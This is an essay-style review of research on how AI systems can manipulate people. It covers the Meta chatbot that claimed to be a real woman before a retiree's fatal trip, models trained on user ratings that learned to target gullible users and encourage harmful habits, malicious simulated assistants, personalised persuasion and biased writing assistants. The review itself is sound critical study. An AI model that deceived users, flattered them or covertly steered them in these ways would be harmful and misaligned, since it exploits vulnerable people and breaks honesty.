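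In one experiment, people imagined a dispute, and in another they talked to an AI about a real past conflict. Cheng (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that sycophantic replies left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The flattery can deprive the other person in the conflict of an apology, and the user has no reason to feel manipulated.

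### A death in New Jersey

The best-documented case of harm is that of Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired man with cognitive impairments who chatted on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a persona created by Meta. Horwitz (2025) reported the case for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*. Wongbandue's family gave Reuters the transcripts, which show the chatbot insisting that it was real and repeatedly inviting him to visit (The Decoder, *Meta's human-like chatbot personas can mislead users and result in real-world harm*). It gave him a made-up New York address with an entry code and asked whether to expect a kiss.

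Wongbandue was hurrying to catch a train to meet "her" when he fell near a car park in New Brunswick and injured his head and neck. He died on 28 March 2025, after three days on life support. The Express Tribune's *Love, lies, and AI* reports that Meta declined to comment on his death or explain why it let chatbots tell users they were real people.

The invitations, the journey and the death are well established, but how far the chatbot was responsible is a matter of judgment. The immediate cause of death was a fall, and nobody can know whether the man would have set out that night for some other reason. International Business Times UK's *Who Is 'Big Sis Billie'?* nevertheless states in its headline that the chatbot "led to" the death. His daughter concluded from the messages that he believed the relationship was genuine, which seems likely since he ignored her pleas to stay at home. There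 is no evidence that anybody at Meta wanted him to travel.

The participants who interacted with Nao knew it was a robot and pitied it anyway, but Wongbandue may have thought he was going to meet a woman. If so, he didn't attribute feelings to a machine, and the decisive falsehood was the claim to be a real person.

### Poor adviser, persuasive companion

In the experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, people who credited ChatGPT with more feeling took slightly less of its advice. Apparent feelings could easily still give a machine influence when it pleads, because people judge pleas differently from advice. Someone deciding whether to believe a machine about the population of Peru wants to know how accurate it is, and its loneliness is irrelevant or a sign of bias. If it begs them to stay when they try to log off, they want to know whether leaving would be unkind, which doesn't depend on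 the machine's accuracy.

The closest thing to a test is a pair of economic games run by Oudah and colleagues. Describing a robot as able to feel pain made people more generous to it, but neither more nor less trusting. However, sending money to a robot is only loosely similar to believing its factual claims.

Nobody seems to have tested the explanation directly. Horstmann and colleagues didn't have their robot give advice, and De Freitas and colleagues measured neither advice-taking nor how much feeling people saw in Jessie. A proper test would tell some people that a chatbot can feel and tell others that the same chatbot can't. The chatbot would answer their factual questions and then ask them not to leave. If the explanation is right, people told that it can feel should take less of its advice and stay longer than the others.

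A useful third task would have the chatbot give personal advice that also supports its plea, such as telling a user that their friends don't really understand them. Someone who discounts a lonely chatbot's answers about geography might still accept its opinion of their friends, but no experiment has tested this yet.

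## Can a machine find and target the people most open to manipulation?

The robot Nao's plea not to be switched off worked on only a minority of people. A manipulator would do better by identifying those people in advance, or by finding a different plea for the rest. Questionnaires about how readily people see minds in things are a poor guide to who will respond to such a plea. Language models have learned to single out a vulnerable minority, but only among simulated users. People often rate a message more highly when it suits their personality, though in the largest experiments personalisation changed opinions only slightly.

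### Who sees minds in machines?

The usual measure is the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire, devised by Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley. Its 15 questions cover animals, natural objects and machines, and one is about how far a tree has a mind of its own. People answer each question from 0 to 10, so totals run from 0 to 150, according to *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic*. That paper also uses a second questionnaire, with questions such as whether people ever suspect their computer of slowing down on purpose after they shout at it.

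People who score high on one of the 15 questions tend to score high on the others, but a high total doesn't mean that someone sees humanlike qualities in everything. In *Predictors of explicit and implicit anthropomorphism in house facades*, 305 people in Germany, Canada and Denmark answered a nine-question version, and their scores didn't predict how much they anthropomorphised house fronts.

The questionnaire scores predict reactions to robots slightly better. In *“Cute Companion” or “Awful Thing”*, a study of robot pets, they accounted for about 6% of the variation in how alive the robots seemed, and their correlation with openness to having a robot companion was 0.21. Suppose that openness to a machine's influence had the same correlation with the scores, and that both followed a bell curve. If a manipulator targeted the top tenth of scorers, only about 18% of them would be among the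 most easily influenced tenth of the population, compared with 10% of people picked at random.

*Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet* reports even less promising results for such a manipulator. Sixty-five people had nearly identical interactions with the robot Pepper, and ten of them spoke of feeling a bond, friendship or something similar. These ten didn't differ significantly from the others in their tendency to anthropomorphise, their empathy or their attitudes to robots. Ten people are too few to rule out a moderate difference, but nobody could easily have picked out these ten by their scores on those measures.

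### Loneliness, age and familiarity

Epley and colleagues' theory predicts that lonely people will see more minds around them, and some evidence supports this. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* describes experiments in which making people feel lonely increased their reported belief in agents such as God and angels, while reminding people of their social ties reduced anthropomorphism. In *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies*, adults' loneliness correlated at 0.22 with how much they anthropomorphised at present, but at only 0.08 with a total that also counted their memories of childhood. This makes sense if loneliness affects how people currently see things.

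*The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues in which loneliness was correlated with anthropomorphism, emotional connection and trust in chatbots, though the correlation doesn't show that loneliness causes them.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) tested 29 characteristics, measured on the first day, as predictors of how much people would anthropomorphise a companion chatbot over the next three weeks. The significant predictors in both of the study's statistical models were the desire to connect socially, beliefs about AI's agency, and two measures of attitudes to robots. All but the first are about AI or robots. A chatbot could probably learn all of them by asking, since people talk freely about what they think of AI.

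The evidence on age is thinner. Children conformed to a group of robots while adults didn't, but this is weak evidence of how adults differ from one another. The death of Thongbue Wongbandue raises concern about older users with cognitive impairments, though a single case can't show how much greater their risk is.

Familiarity doesn't have a simple effect either. In Colombatto and colleagues' experiment, frequent users of companion apps attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT but took less of its advice. In *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026), participants' affinity for technology had no detectable effect on how artificial or Machiavellian they found a conversational agent, but most of them were keen on technology, which makes an effect harder to find.

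The same experiment suggests that a tendency to anthropomorphise could sometimes protect people. This tendency accounted for about 15% of the variation in how Machiavellian people found the agent, after allowing for other factors, while which version of the agent they met made no detectable difference. If people who more readily see a mind in a machine are also quicker to suspect it of scheming, they may be more careful with it.

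None of this shows that people who see more mind in machines are easier to influence. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on chatbots and mental illness, calls the direct evidence limited and cites only the experiment on country populations. In that experiment, people who thought the AI was more intelligent took more of its advice, but people who thought it was more conscious did not. A manipulator who wants people to believe false facts would therefore target those who think highly of AI's intelligence. Lonely people might be more likely to keep talking when a chatbot pleads with them not to leave, but that's a guess.

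### A model that learned whom to encourage

A machine may not need a questionnaire if it can learn from people's reactions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get good ratings from simulated users. In one part of the study, the model played a therapist to users tempted by things like gambling, drugs or theft.

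Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote each user's background and opening message. A copy of Llama then played the user and rated the therapist's reply from 1 to 10. The researchers used the probability P(k) that it assigned to each rating k to calculate an average,

reward = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

For example, if it gave a 60% chance to a rating of 8 and a 40% chance to a rating of 6, the reward was 7.2. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as if users had clicked "thumbs up" and the bottom sixteenth as "thumbs down". They trained the therapist to produce more replies like those in the top group and fewer like those in the bottom group, without instructing it to manipulate anyone, and then repeated the process with the new version.

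Most of the simulated users had descriptions implying they were independent, and they rewarded sensible advice. The others, whom Williams and colleagues call "gameable", had descriptions implying they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they gave high ratings to replies that encouraged their harmful habit. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the therapist chatbot learned to encourage their habit while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

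In one example from the study, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called her plan clever and told her how to keep anyone from noticing. A company might easily miss behaviour like this if it affected only a few users. After training in which 2% of users were gameable, the model scored the same as before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

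A description that more or less calls a user gullible is an obvious clue, so the researchers tried other versions in which half of the users were gameable. When they removed the description and left subtle clues in the opening message, the model distinguished users poorly after one message but could tell them apart after two. In another version, the only clue was the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to use this clue faster than it had learned to use the descriptions. Evidently, it could target users without any notion of vulnerability, as long as something predicted whose approval it could win by encouraging them.

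The hardest version gave both types of user identical openings, so the model could tell them apart only from how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users. With equal numbers of each, about 79% of its harmful conversations were with gameable users. But if it made mistakes at the same rate when only 2% of users were gameable, the share would be

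(0.02 × 0.75) / (0.02 × 0.75 + 0.98 × 0.20) ≈ 0.07

More than nine in ten of the model's harmful conversations would then be with people who disliked its behaviour and might complain. Williams and colleagues expect the error rates to change with the mix of users, because training would penalise so many mistakes. The model would probably become more cautious and so miss more of the people it could exploit.

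### What simulated users leave out

The researchers built a reliable link between each user's description and the ratings that user gave. Real people are less consistent, and a gullible person may still dislike bad advice or never rate anything. Williams and colleagues reply that only a small fraction of real users would need to give such feedback. That seems right, but a model would also have to recognise those users from much less clear information.

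A user can also approve of a response without being influenced by it. The simulated users in the therapy setting already wanted to gamble or steal, so the model could please them by agreeing. In another setting, users were undecided about trying something harmful, and the trained model made them much more likely to do it, partly by leaving out the drawbacks. But all of those users were gameable, and another language model made their decisions.

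Williams and colleagues didn't experiment on real people because it would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They point instead to work by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human raters' feedback led models to mislead the raters. That result supports the general worry about training on feedback, though a model usually knows too little about its raters to target them individually.

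The study didn't measure perceived agency either. The descriptions of gameable users mention trust in the chatbot's advice, which is closer to perceived capability. The result is best read as showing that ordinary training for user approval can produce targeting without anyone intending it, at least in small models from 2024.

### Tactics for lunch and for whistleblowing

In a later simulation, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025, *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*) had language models act as AI assistants and advise simulated users on eight decisions, from what to eat for lunch to whether to move abroad for a job. The assistants already knew the users' personalities, and a fifth of them were told to lead the user to a decision against the user's own goals.

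These assistants adapted their tactics to the decision and the person. One simulated user was thinking of reporting unethical behaviour at work. The assistant praised his father's integrity, warned the user that he might end up in a dead-end job, and suggested a less direct approach that would protect his career and pay for his dog's food. For financial decisions, malicious assistants encouraged risky choices.

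Simulated users accepted 2% of the malicious assistants' recommendations when the assistants made a single recommendation without planning. Letting the assistants plan beforehand raised this to 15%, and letting them also respond once to the user's objections raised it to 36%. However, Pi and colleagues didn't test malicious assistants that knew nothing about the user, so we can't tell from this experiment whether personalization helped. Real people may also be much easier or harder to persuade than the simulated users.

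### Adverts for extraverts

There is more evidence from real people on whether tailoring a message helps. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) ran seven experiments with 1,788 participants in total, using messages from GPT-3 and ChatGPT. To get an iPhone advert for extraverts, for instance, they simply asked for one aimed at "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic".

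In the first experiment, 120 people compared adverts written for opposite ends of a personality trait. Extraverts tended to prefer the extraverted version, and people open to new experiences preferred the version written for them. Agreeable people showed no such preference in this experiment or in two later ones. Telling people that an AI had tailored the adverts to different personalities made no detectable difference.

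In later experiments, participants also said how much they would pay for the product or donate to the politician making the speech. The table gives standardised effects, roughly in standard deviations, but the designs differ too much for an exact comparison.

| What people saw | Effect on rating of the message | Effect on amount they said they'd pay |
|---|---|---|
| Several iPhone adverts, including one for extraverts | 0.35 | 0.26 |
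| One iPhone advert, for extraverts or introverts | 0.25 | 0.04 (not significant) |
| One climate speech, stressing fairness or loyalty | 0.23 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Advert for a weekend in Rome, personalised or generic | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Advert for Nike trainers, personalised or generic | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.17 (not significant) |

The personalised advert for Rome raised the average amount people said they would spend by $117. Across all the experiments, 20 of the 33 effects that Matz and colleagues tested were statistically significant. Personalisation therefore seems to make people like a message more, at least for some traits and products. But the evidence that it changes what they would pay is inconsistent, and nobody in the experiments paid anything.

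### Political conversations

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested personalisation on a far larger scale. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed a political issue with a language model and rated their agreement with a position on it before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. The simplest was to give the model the person's initial opinion and their explanation of it. Another was to train the model on conversations that came with this information and nine other facts about the person, such as age and political party. The third used a separate model to choose, from several possible replies, the one most likely to persuade that person.

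On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points, and no personalisation method added more than one point. Instructing the model to focus on facts and evidence moved them 2.29 points more than a basic instruction to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, so personalisation had roughly the same effect as making one or two more claims. The claims didn't have to be accurate to persuade people. For one version of GPT-4o, 78% of claims were accurate under other instructions, but only 62% were accurate when it was told to focus on information.

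The effect of personalisation is small but distinguishable from zero. It could still be useful to a campaign that reaches millions of people and already has the data.

### Why the two studies disagree

Most of the clear effects in Matz and colleagues' experiments were on people's ratings of a message, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far opinions moved. People can find an advert appealing without changing their minds. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, people rated real political adverts as more persuasive when the adverts matched their openness to experience, but these ratings also don't show whether the adverts changed their views.

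The comparisons differed too. Most of Matz and colleagues' experiments compared a message that suited the person with one written for somebody else. If a matching advert scores 0.2 above a neutral one and a mismatched advert 0.2 below it, the gap between them is 0.4, but a company that switched from neutral adverts to matching ones would gain only 0.2. The adverts for Rome and the trainers avoid this problem, but only the Rome adverts had a clear effect.

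A model can also adapt to someone during a conversation, without any stored data. Someone who says in their first message that they oppose a new tax because of their small business has already told the model what to address. Hackenburg and colleagues' unpersonalised conversations were therefore probably partly tailored, which would leave little for the extra information to add.

The subject of the message may also matter. A personalised advert that mentions Rome's nightlife can tell an extravert something useful about whether they would enjoy the trip, but the evidence for a tax policy is much the same for every reader. Personality may also be more useful to a persuader than the opinions and demographics that Hackenburg and colleagues used. No experiment here separates these explanations, but I think the differences in measures and comparisons account for much of the disagreement.

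Both studies also averaged their results over ordinary online participants. A tailored message that has almost no effect on most people could still work very well on a vulnerable few, and an average would barely show it. The studies therefore can't rule out the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues produced in simulation.

### Changing the machine to suit the person

A manipulator could keep the arguments the same and change what the machine seems to be, making it sound friendly to a lonely person and expert to someone who admires competence. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for tailoring the arguments.

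Matching a machine's personality to the user's is an old idea. *Vibe Check* (2025) reviews earlier work in which people liked a machine more when its personality matched theirs, and in which customers were more willing to buy from a service chatbot about as extraverted as they were. But it also describes a study in which people preferred a character whose personality complemented their own, and another in which matching a health assistant to the user brought no significant benefit.

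Recent work hasn't made the case much stronger. *Exploring the Effects of Personality in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026) used virtual agents based on the voices of people with known personalities. Users liked extraverted agents more, but matching the agent's personality to the user's had no significant effect on how users perceived the agent.

Even where matching improves people's impressions, it may not change what they do. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites an experiment by Ruijten in which matching a system's style to the user's personality improved perceptions but didn't make the system more persuasive. A dominant style persuaded people more in general, although they liked it less. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, an AI's personality changed how trustworthy and competent it seemed but didn't affect donations.

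These experiments matched personality but didn't tailor how competent the machine seemed to each user, which may be harder to do through manner alone. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), about 2,400 people talked to chatbots with more or less humanlike designs. The most humanlike version seemed more humanlike to them, but no more intelligent, competent or conscious. If people accept a chatbot's advice based on how intelligent it seems, giving it a friendlier manner may have little effect.

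## Can a machine exploit people's sense of their own control?

A manipulator might do better with a machine that leaves people feeling that every decision was their own than with one that seems to have a mind. This feeling, called the sense of agency, is easy to distort in the laboratory, and people who write with a biased AI assistant can change their views while feeling fully in charge. It's less clear whether the feeling of control helps cause such changes or only accompanies them.

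### How the feeling arises

The comparator theory comes from research on movement. When someone reaches for a light switch, their brain predicts what they will see and feel, then compares the prediction with what happens. If the two match, they feel that they caused the result. If somebody else pushes their arm, there is no matching prediction, and the movement doesn't feel like theirs. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) points out that the theory treats this comparison as unconscious. People are aware only of the feeling it produces, so they can't check how it arose.

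Wegner and Wheatley (1999), in *Apparent Mental Causation*, proposed that people also use their conscious thoughts to judge whether they caused an action. Someone feels that they willed an action if they thought of it just beforehand (priority), if the thought fits the action (consistency), and if nothing else seems to have caused it (exclusivity). A diner who thinks of soup and then orders it, with no apparent outside influence, meets all three conditions. This judgment is usually right, but a manipulator could create the same feeling by prompting the thought of soup just before the diner orders and concealing the prompt's influence.

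### When the feeling is wrong

Wegner and Wheatley tested the priority condition by having a participant share a computer mouse with someone who secretly worked for the experimenters. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Mind's Self-Portrait* describes how both put their fingers on a small board on top of the mouse and moved a cursor around a picture full of objects. Sometimes the accomplice forced the cursor to stop on an object whose name the participant had just heard through headphones. Hearing the name shortly before the stop made participants more inclined to say they had intended it.

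However, the participants were moving the board too. They may have meant only that they had contributed to a joint movement, which would be a smaller mistake than feeling they had willed something they didn't do.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), a researcher showed participants two photographs of young women and asked which was more attractive. An independent group had judged the women equally attractive, according to Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion*. On some trials, the researcher secretly swapped the photographs before asking participants to explain their choice. Participants often failed to notice the swap and gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness.

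Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards suggested participants had missed the swap rather than been too polite to mention it. The effect also extends beyond faces that are hard to choose between. When members of the team later swapped one jam or tea for another, people detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even with flavours as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

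Little was at stake in these choices, and the researchers changed the result after people had chosen. The closest equivalent with a machine might be an assistant that books a slightly different hotel from the one its user picked. The user might miss the change and even explain why they wanted that hotel, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### Fewer options, same feeling

Mitelut and colleagues argue that an AI system could take away much of people's real control while leaving their feeling of control intact. Their main concern is "intent-aligned" systems, which try to do what people want. People's wants depend partly on what they see and hear, so a system that aims for their approval can either find better ways to satisfy their existing goals or make those goals simpler and easier to satisfy. People can't detect this change in their goals from their sense of agency, because they compare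 results with their intentions without checking where the intentions came from.

By "agency", Mitelut and colleagues mean people's real ability to pursue worthwhile goals in the future. They measure it by adding up the value of the goals available to a person:

F = f(g₁) + f(g₂) + … + f(gₙ)

Here f(g) reflects both how much a goal would contribute to a person's well-being and whether that person can achieve it. They propose that AI systems should protect this total as well as satisfy people's wishes. To stop a system from trading away some goals for gains in others, they multiply the value of any goal that has lost value by a penalty factor.

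As written, though, the penalty fails when a goal disappears. Suppose a person has two goals worth 5 each, for a total of 10, and the system can raise one to 11 by reducing the other to 0. Multiplying 0 by the penalty still gives 0, so the new total is 11 and the system should go ahead. Subtracting a fixed amount for each lost goal would avoid this.

### A simulated person with four choices

To show how a well-meaning system could remove options, Mitelut and colleagues ran a series of simulations. In the simplest, a program watched a simulated person choose at random between four actions. These paid 1, 4, 10 or 100 points, with probabilities of 100%, 25%, 10% and 1%, so each was worth 1 point on average. After each choice, the program updated its estimate of that action's value:

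new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward − old estimate)

This rule gives recent results a lot of weight. If the program correctly values the riskiest action at 1, a single win raises its estimate to 10.9. After 23 losses in a row, the estimate then falls below 1, and the action looks worse than the safe one. Over 10,000 choices, the program ranked the four actions best 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time, though all four were equally good.

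In the next simulation, the value of each action to the person drifted at random, and they continued to choose all four about equally often. Mitelut and colleagues then added a program that recommended the action it predicted the person would value most. Each recommendation also increased that action's value to the person by 1/200 of the size of the random changes. Over 10,000 choices, the person came to choose only one action.

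Such small nudges can matter because nudges in a constant direction add up, while most of the random changes cancel out. If the random changes have a typical size s, after n steps they have moved a value by about s × √n, and the nudges have moved it by 0.005 × s × n. After 10,000 steps, the random changes come to about 100s and the nudges to 50s. The program also directs its nudges towards whichever action is already ahead, so the lead tends to grow.

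### From the simulation to people

The simulated person had no feelings, so the simulation can't show that people would still feel in control as their options disappeared. Mitelut and colleagues also assumed the influence of the recommendations instead of measuring it. They call it "provably likely" that superhuman AI systems would find ways to change how people choose, which is much more than a simulation with four actions can establish.

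The result also depends on people's preferences having no tendency to recover. Real people get bored of eating the same thing, or have friends who suggest something else. Suppose that at each step a preference moves 1% of the way back to its original level. The nudges can then never shift it by more than

0.005s / 0.01 = 0.5s

while the random changes typically move it by about 7s. The same recommendations that reduced four options to one would then hardly matter. Some preferences probably recover like this and others don't, so the argument seems stronger for habits that people rarely reconsider than for what they eat.

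It's also debatable whether the simulated person was worse off, since they earned more reward with the recommendations than without them. Mitelut and colleagues nevertheless call this type of result "catastrophic for humanity's future", because they value having options. Valuing options seems reasonable for choices such as careers or political views, but less so when someone has found their favourite sandwich.

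Some human evidence suggests that advice from a machine changes people's later judgments. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the answer of an AI biased in one direction. They changed 33% of their answers when the AI disagreed with them and 0.3% when it agreed, and their own judgments became more biased. This supports the idea of a feedback loop, but it may not apply to decisions about what to want in life, which are very different from judging faces for 300 trials.

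### A little control over an algorithm

A feeling of control can also make people more willing to use a machine. People often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were considerably more likely to use an imperfect algorithm's forecasts if they could adjust them. This was true even when they could make only small adjustments, and allowing larger ones made relatively little difference. People who could adjust the forecasts were also more satisfied with the process and thought better of the algorithm.

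In those experiments, using the algorithm more helped people forecast better. But a dishonest operator could offer the same kind of control while giving up little influence over the result. If users can change a forecast by at most 2 points, a forecast deliberately set 20 points too high will still be at least 18 points too high after they correct it. The experiments didn't test whether people would accept bad forecasts in return for being able to adjust them slightly.

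### Writing with a biased assistant

The best evidence of influence that people don't notice comes from AI writing assistants that suggest how to continue a sentence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant biased for or against it. People with a biased assistant were twice as likely as those without an assistant to write a paragraph that agreed with its bias (Waldron, 2023, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*), and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

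*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) investigated how this happens, using records of 1,291 writing sessions from the earlier experiment and interviews with 19 new participants, who watched replays of their own sessions. The assistant, based on the now very old GPT-3, suggested text whenever the writer paused for about two seconds. Writers often stopped working out what they thought and instead judged whether they agreed with the suggestion. On average, those with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but saved only about 7.5% of the time, apparently because they spent so long reading suggestions.

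It took little for people to agree with a suggestion. One person had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another recognised that they had moved away from their neutral position but was comfortable with it, since they could always have changed the text. A third said the assistant hadn't influenced them, because they had rejected some of its suggestions.

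These writers were right to feel they had some control, because they could reject or edit any suggestion. But as Bhat and colleagues point out, they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant showed them. The session records show that this affected what they wrote. People with the positive assistant wrote more about topics like global connections, while those with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness. The earlier experiment assigned people to the assistants at random, so this difference is hard to explain by what they already wanted to say.

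Three of the 19 participants found the assistant a constant intrusion. One of them noticed its positive bias and argued against it, but was still writing about a topic the assistant had chosen.

A newer study, published by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues in March 2026, found similar effects on more serious subjects. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes the results. More than 2,500 people took part in two experiments on issues such as the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote. On a five-point scale, those with a biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than those without one. People who accepted none of its suggestions also shifted. Similarly, a writer in Bhat and colleagues' study said they rejected a suggestion but kept thinking about it and wanted to write their own version of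 it.

About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and a disclaimer about AI mistakes did little to help. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* likewise describes the influence as covert. Some suggestions gave reasons that people could assess, such as the claim that the death penalty violates the US Constitution. The manipulative part was the hidden, one-sided selection, because people who thought the suggestions were balanced had little reason to wonder what was missing.

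People may not reject an assistant even when they notice what it does. In Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues' *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs about their political opinions with and without AI. The AI made them seem more opinionated, competent and privileged to readers. The writers objected to many of these changes, but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning about them. When the researchers reduced the changes that writers disliked, writers became less willing to accept the text. People may therefore knowingly give up some control over how they come across in exchange for better prose.

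### A partner called Bobby

A machine that visibly acts on its own may instead make people feel less in control. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026) tested this in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency*. Participants watched a circle grow on a screen and pressed a key to stop it. The longer they waited, the fewer points they lost, but if the circle turned red, they lost the maximum. In some rounds they worked alone, and in others a virtual partner called Bobby could also stop the circle. Bobby was a smiling face run by a simple program.

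The researchers measured the sense of agency in two ways. Participants rated their control from 1 to 100, and they estimated the time between a tone that sounded when the circle stopped and a change in the circle's colour. People tend to perceive the gap between their own action and its result as shorter than it is, an effect called temporal binding, so shorter estimates supposedly indicate a stronger sense of agency. The table gives the estimated time divided by the real time.

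| Situation | Control rating, experiment 1 | Control rating, experiment 2 | Time ratio, experiment 1 | Time ratio, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 68.7 | 71.6 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Bobby only watches | – | 69.7 | – | 0.87 |
| Bobby can act | 63.5 | 62.0 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

When Bobby could act, people rated their control lower, but their time estimates suggested a stronger sense of agency. Le and colleagues think the ratings reflect a conscious judgment about who was responsible, while the time estimates reflect how strongly people link an action to its effect.

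The ratings are easier to interpret. They fell clearly when Bobby could intervene but not when it only watched. The time estimates didn't differ significantly between those two situations, so they don't show that Bobby's ability to act mattered. Other studies have found temporal binding with involuntary movements and between events that nobody intended. Binding may therefore measure whether people perceive a cause, and be a poor measure of whether they feel in control.

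People may feel less in control partly because they see the machine as an agent. Le and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Ciardo and others in which people reported less control when a robot could stop a balloon from bursting, but not when a mechanical pump could. If so, a manipulator who wants people to feel that a decision is theirs should make the machine look like a tool, as a writing assistant does. But Le and colleagues found no correlation between people's general tendency to anthropomorphise and either measure, and they didn't ask how much agency people saw in Bobby itself.

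### Feeling more capable

Outside the laboratory, chatbots can also make people feel more in control of their lives. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used diaries and long interviews to study 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and July 2025. Google funded the study and employed several of its authors. The paper defines "perceived agency" as people's belief that they can shape their lives, which is broader than feeling that they caused a particular action.

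Many participants said that chatbots had increased this ability, so they tended to forgive the chatbots' mistakes. One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her with more important things, including leaving a religious cult.

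People whose lives were unpredictable or who had little support gained the most. One participant, Angela, relied on a chatbot as an adviser, a nutritionist and a "big sister", and credited it with helping her leave her partner. Someone in her position could lose a great deal if the chatbot's advice served another person's interests. People who doubted their own abilities also tended to defer to the chatbot and blame themselves when things went wrong, which would make bad advice harder for them to recognise.

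But the study can't show that feeling more capable makes people tolerate errors, because Beacock and colleagues recruited people who already used chatbots every day. Anyone who had given up after a serious mistake was unlikely to take part. It's also unclear whether the gains were real. Someone who says a chatbot improved their career may be right, may have advanced just as far without it, or may be losing skills they will need later. Several participants worried about losing skills, including one who had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum.

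### Testing the feeling itself

No study has yet shown both that a machine can reduce people's real control over something important while they still feel in charge, and that this feeling makes them easier to exploit. The writing experiments come closest, but they didn't vary how much control people felt, so writers might have changed their views just as much if they had felt rushed or pressured by the assistant. Le and colleagues did vary how much control people felt, but Bobby wasn't trying to persuade anyone.

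Researchers could test this directly by giving all participants the same shopping assistant, which would recommend an overpriced product. Half of the participants would also get a slider that supposedly adjusted how the assistant weighed price against quality but did nothing. If the people with the slider felt more in control and bought the product more often, the false feeling of control would have given the machine influence. If they felt more in control but didn't buy the product more often, the illusion would be of little use to a manipulator.

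## What protects people, and how well does it work?

The most common legal safeguard is to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. This mainly helps people who might otherwise take it for a person, and does much less for those who already know it is a machine. Warnings about a machine's purpose seem to work somewhat better. In the experiments, the clearest protection is to stop the machine from making manipulative appeals at all, but that depends on the company that profits from them.

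### When people learn that their partner is a bot

The best evidence that disclosure changes behaviour comes from *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, a 2019 paper by Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues. In their experiment, 698 people each played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either a human or a bot. Each player in this game earns more by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. The researchers told roughly half the participants the truth about whether their partner was a human or a bot, and told the rest the opposite.

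In a 50-round game, a bot was slightly better than humans at getting people to cooperate (46% of decisions compared with 41%). But people who thought they were playing a bot cooperated less throughout the game, whether or not they were right. Disclosure reduced cooperation with the bot by about ten percentage points, which eliminated its advantage. The researchers told another 190 people that they would do better if they treated the bot like a human, but this made no difference.

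Disclosure probably didn't protect anyone here. The bot's program rewarded cooperation, and people who cooperated more tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.58), so those who held back probably lost money. The same caution would have helped them against a bot programmed to exploit trusting partners, but the experiment didn't include one.

### Labels on arguments

Disclosure seems to matter less when a machine offers arguments. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,601 Americans, who read an AI-written message about a policy such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some were told that a human policy expert did, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label changed this by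 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the label is unlikely to have removed more than about a fifth of the effect.

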